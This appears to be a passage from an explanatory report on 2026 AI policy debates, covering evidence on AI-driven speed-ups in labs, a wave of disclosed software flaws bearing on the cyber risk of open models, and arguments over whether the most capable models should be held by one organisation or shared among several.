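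The evidence from late 2026 does not settle this. METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up suggests that companies already gain a lot from their own models, which supports those who worry about exclusive access. The failures on tasks that need judgement support the other side. Newsroom America reported that Kapoor told MIT Technology Review these results were no surprise and that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

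Cybersecurity has been the first hard test of resilience. In October, companies disclosed a wave of critical software flaws, which led Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, to reconsider how dangerous open models might be. Emergency teams were under strain, but Lambert thought their extra work might mean the system was coping. Disclosure also gives defenders a chance to act first, though it doesn't show how many flaws attackers had found and kept to themselves.

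Both sides object to a single organisation holding the best AI, though for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor want tools to spread so that defences do not depend on a few gatekeepers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want several independent groups to share the most dangerous abilities and watch one another. Such sharing can be much narrower than public release. The approved list for Mythos 5 in June met part of this demand, but one cabinet secretary could change the list, and the company that built the model did not need to be on it.
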